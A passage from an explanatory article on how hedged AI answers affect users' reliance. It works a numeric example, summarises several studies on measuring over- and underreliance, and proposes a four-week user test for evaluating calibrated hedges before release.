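| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 18 | 12 | 10.5 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 79 | 76 | 82.75 |

If "trust" means the share of answers users follow, the version without hedges scores 90%, the one that hedges everything scores 60%, and the one that hedges selectively scores 77.5%. A developer who wants more trust would choose the first, and one who worries about overreliance might choose the second. But this score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, hedging everything makes users reject six more wrong ones than they would without hedges, but also 24 more right ones. Selective hedging makes them reject 7.5 more wrong answers and only five more right ones.

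Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose that following a right answer gains one point, following a wrong one loses $c$ points, and not following an answer scores zero. The totals are

$$72-18c,\qquad 48-12c,\qquad 67-10.5c$$

for no hedges, a hedge on everything and selective hedges. Selective hedges beat no hedges whenever $c$ is above two-thirds. A hedge on everything beats no hedges only when $c$ is above 4, but by then both totals are negative and users would do better to ignore the assistant. So hedging everything is never the best choice in this example.

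The bottom row of the table gives a stricter test. Someone who followed all 100 answers would make 80 right decisions, and someone who looked everything up would make 70. Only the selective hedges let users do better than both.

### Following too many answers, or the wrong ones

Users can lose out by following an assistant too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses by comparing people with an ideal user who has the same information and always makes the best use of it. Let $R$ be the ideal user's score and $B$ the score of real users. $R_m$ is the score of an ideal user who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real users do. Then

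$$R-B=(R-R_m)+(R_m-B)$$

The loss from following too many or too few answers is $R-R_m$, and the loss from choosing the wrong ones to follow is $R_m-B$.

Guo, Wu and colleagues count reliance only where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. The example is simpler if the user either follows each answer or looks it up. With selective hedges, the ideal user follows the 75 unhedged answers, of which 70 are right, and looks up the 25 hedged ones. Looking those up adds 17.5 right decisions, so $R$ = 87.5.

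The real users follow 77.5 answers and score 82.75. An ideal user following that many would add 2.5 hedged answers and score 86.75. The real users lose only 0.75 right decisions by following too many answers, but four by following the wrong ones. Making the assistant's hedges easier to notice might help them choose which answers to follow, but making it sound less sure overall wouldn't.

When every answer carries a hedge, users can't tell which ones to look up. Their best option is to follow all 100 answers, which would give them 80 right decisions. They make 76, and the shortfall of four is entirely due to following too few answers.

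This method can change how we explain an experiment's results. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI. The original researchers had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did accept the AI's answers more often than was ideal, but this accounted for little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions.

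In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal user would have gained little by adding their own judgment. Testers should avoid such tasks, because people who follow every answer will look as if they are using the AI wisely.

The ideal user's score is hard to estimate when every question is different, because the calculation can count coincidences in the data as patterns that someone could have spotted. The study's conclusions held in a check that grouped similar cases together.

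### Why results are hard to compare

Researchers don't agree on what to measure. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) reviewed 58 studies published between 1976 and 2024 and identified 68 measures of uncertainty, which it sorted into three main types. One type is trait uncertainty ("trait" is psychologists' term for a lasting characteristic of a person). One study might measure how uneasy people generally are about uncertainty, and another how doubtful a text made them feel. Both may report effects on "uncertainty", but averaging their results would make little sense.

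*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. If an experiment measures only overreliance, an assistant that hedges every answer would appear to succeed, because the experiment would miss the correct answers that people rejected.

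The word "overreliance" has several meanings. When someone switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, Schemmer and colleagues call this correct AI reliance, while another approach in the review calls it "beneficial over-reliance". When the person and the AI make the same mistake from the start, the traditional definition counts this as overreliance, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case. Guo, Wu and colleagues define overreliance across answers rather than for each one, as following the AI more often than an ideal user would.

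Reports would be easier to compare if they listed how many right and how many wrong answers people saw, and how many of each they followed. Readers could then calculate whichever measure they preferred.

The choice of participants also limits comparisons. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis also found little research on how reliance develops over time.

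### A game that tests the wording

A developer may want to test the wording of hedges before running a long experiment. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a game for this in *Rel-A.I.* A player sees a question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer. The player then chooses whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. Relying on a right answer gains points, relying on a wrong one loses points, and looking it up scores zero.

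The game shows that a phrase's effect can depend on the other phrases an agent uses. In one of three experiments, each with 50 people, players met two AI agents, one that used phrases of high and moderate confidence and one that used phrases of moderate and low confidence. Players relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when the less confident agent used them, perhaps because "I think it's" sounds fairly sure next to "I'm not sure".

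Yet players rated that agent less competent than the other (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35), and fewer wanted to work with it again (40%, against 74%). A trust rating would have been misleading about how people treated these phrases. A calibration score could have missed the difference too, since both agents could be perfectly calibrated.

Players also relied on phrases of moderate confidence more often in college mathematics (58.5% of the time) than in law (49.6%). Opening with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by less than two points on average, though it made the agent seem much warmer.

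The game hides the answers, so reliance rates alone can't show whether players relied on the right ones, and players can't use their own knowledge to spot a mistake. Their scores also didn't affect their pay. A developer could adapt the game by using the phrases its own model writes when answering real questions. The developer would then know which phrases introduced right answers, and could show players the full answers in a second round.

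### Can a model play the reader?

Language models could play such games thousands of times at little cost. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) asked open models with up to 72 billion parameters whether they would rely on each answer to the questions about mathematics, philosophy, religion and law. They then compared the models' choices with those of the human players.

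In the more carefully balanced of two tests, the best model's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. When answers in college mathematics used phrases such as "I'm certain it's", people relied on the answers 90% of the time and the model 43%. The model's estimates of how reliance differed between academic subjects were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no difference would have been off by only 4.6 points.

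The larger models ranked the conditions in roughly the right order, mostly because they relied more on confident phrases than on unsure ones. Swapping the order of the two options, which should not matter, changed their reliance rates by four to eight points on average. Asking models to play people with different habits, such as checking answers often, brought one model's overall rates closer to people's but made its differences between subjects less accurate.

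Wang and Hu did not test any of the leading commercial models, which may do better. They also had to guess which phrase people had seen with which question. For now, simulated readers may help developers discard obviously bad wording, but developers shouldn't use them to choose which version to release.

### A test before release

A fuller test could run for four weeks with people who might use the assistant, including specialists, novices and people with little numerical training. Developers would need to try this proposed design on a small scale first. It would randomly assign participants to four groups, all with access to a search engine.

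| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| No AI | The questions only |
| No hedges | The assistant's answers without any hedges |
| Shuffled hedges | The same answers, with hedges placed at random |
| Matched hedges | The same answers, with hedges where the model's confidence is low |

The test includes a shuffled group, which gets as many hedges as the matched group, because hedges can make people more careful even when they carry no information. This seems to have happened in the medical search experiment by Kim and colleagues. If the matched group does no better than the shuffled one, connecting the hedges to the model's confidence hasn't helped. Developers should choose the confidence threshold for hedging using a separate set of questions and keep it fixed during the test.

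The assistant should make mistakes about as often as it does in ordinary use. Adding errors would save time but teach people that the assistant is less reliable than it is. If it is wrong 10% of the time and each person asks ten questions a day for 20 days, each will see about 20 wrong answers.

Some mistakes should cost participants a few cents and others several dollars, because people may check more carefully when more depends on the answer. The questions should also cover several subjects. Warren and colleagues found that people were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw, so results from trivia questions may not apply to medical ones. Medical questions should concern fictional patients, and everyone should receive the correct answers at the end.

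A test should give people feedback on the right answers in some subjects but not others, with the subjects chosen at random for each person. This imitates ordinary use, where people discover only some mistakes. If people follow hedged answers less often only in subjects with feedback, the hedges probably won't protect them in subjects without it, where they need protection most.

Testers should compare how people treat hedged and unhedged answers in the first and last weeks of a test, because a test that lasted only an afternoon would miss changes over time. In the example with 100 answers, users at first followed 40% of hedged answers. If that rose to 70% by the fourth week, they would follow 15 wrong answers instead of 10.5.

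Testers could also switch some people to a weaker model in the third week, with hedges that reflect its lower confidence. If people's trust is warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, they should rely on the assistant less after the switch. Once a week, people could rate the assistant's competence and honesty and estimate how many of its last 20 answers were right. The estimate is more useful than the ratings because testers can compare it with the true number.

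*Expert consensus.* The test should include a few questions on which the assistant disagrees with nearly all specialists. Half the participants would see an answer that states the consensus first, and the other half would see only the assistant's own view. Testers would then ask participants what share of specialists hold each view and what they themselves would do. A good answer leaves people with an accurate idea of what specialists think, even if the assistant's argument persuades them. The test should also include questions on which specialists are divided, to catch an assistant that makes every question sound settled.

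Developers should decide what counts as success before they see the results. One reasonable rule is that people with matched hedges must follow fewer wrong answers than people in either of the other AI groups, and make better decisions than people in all three other groups. The rule should also limit how many right answers they miss and how much extra time they spend checking. Developers should apply the rule to each type of user separately, since a gain for specialists could hide a loss for novices.

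A four-week test takes too long to run before every small update. Developers could run it before major releases and use a one-day version in between. They could also repeat the full test whenever the model's confidence becomes worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.
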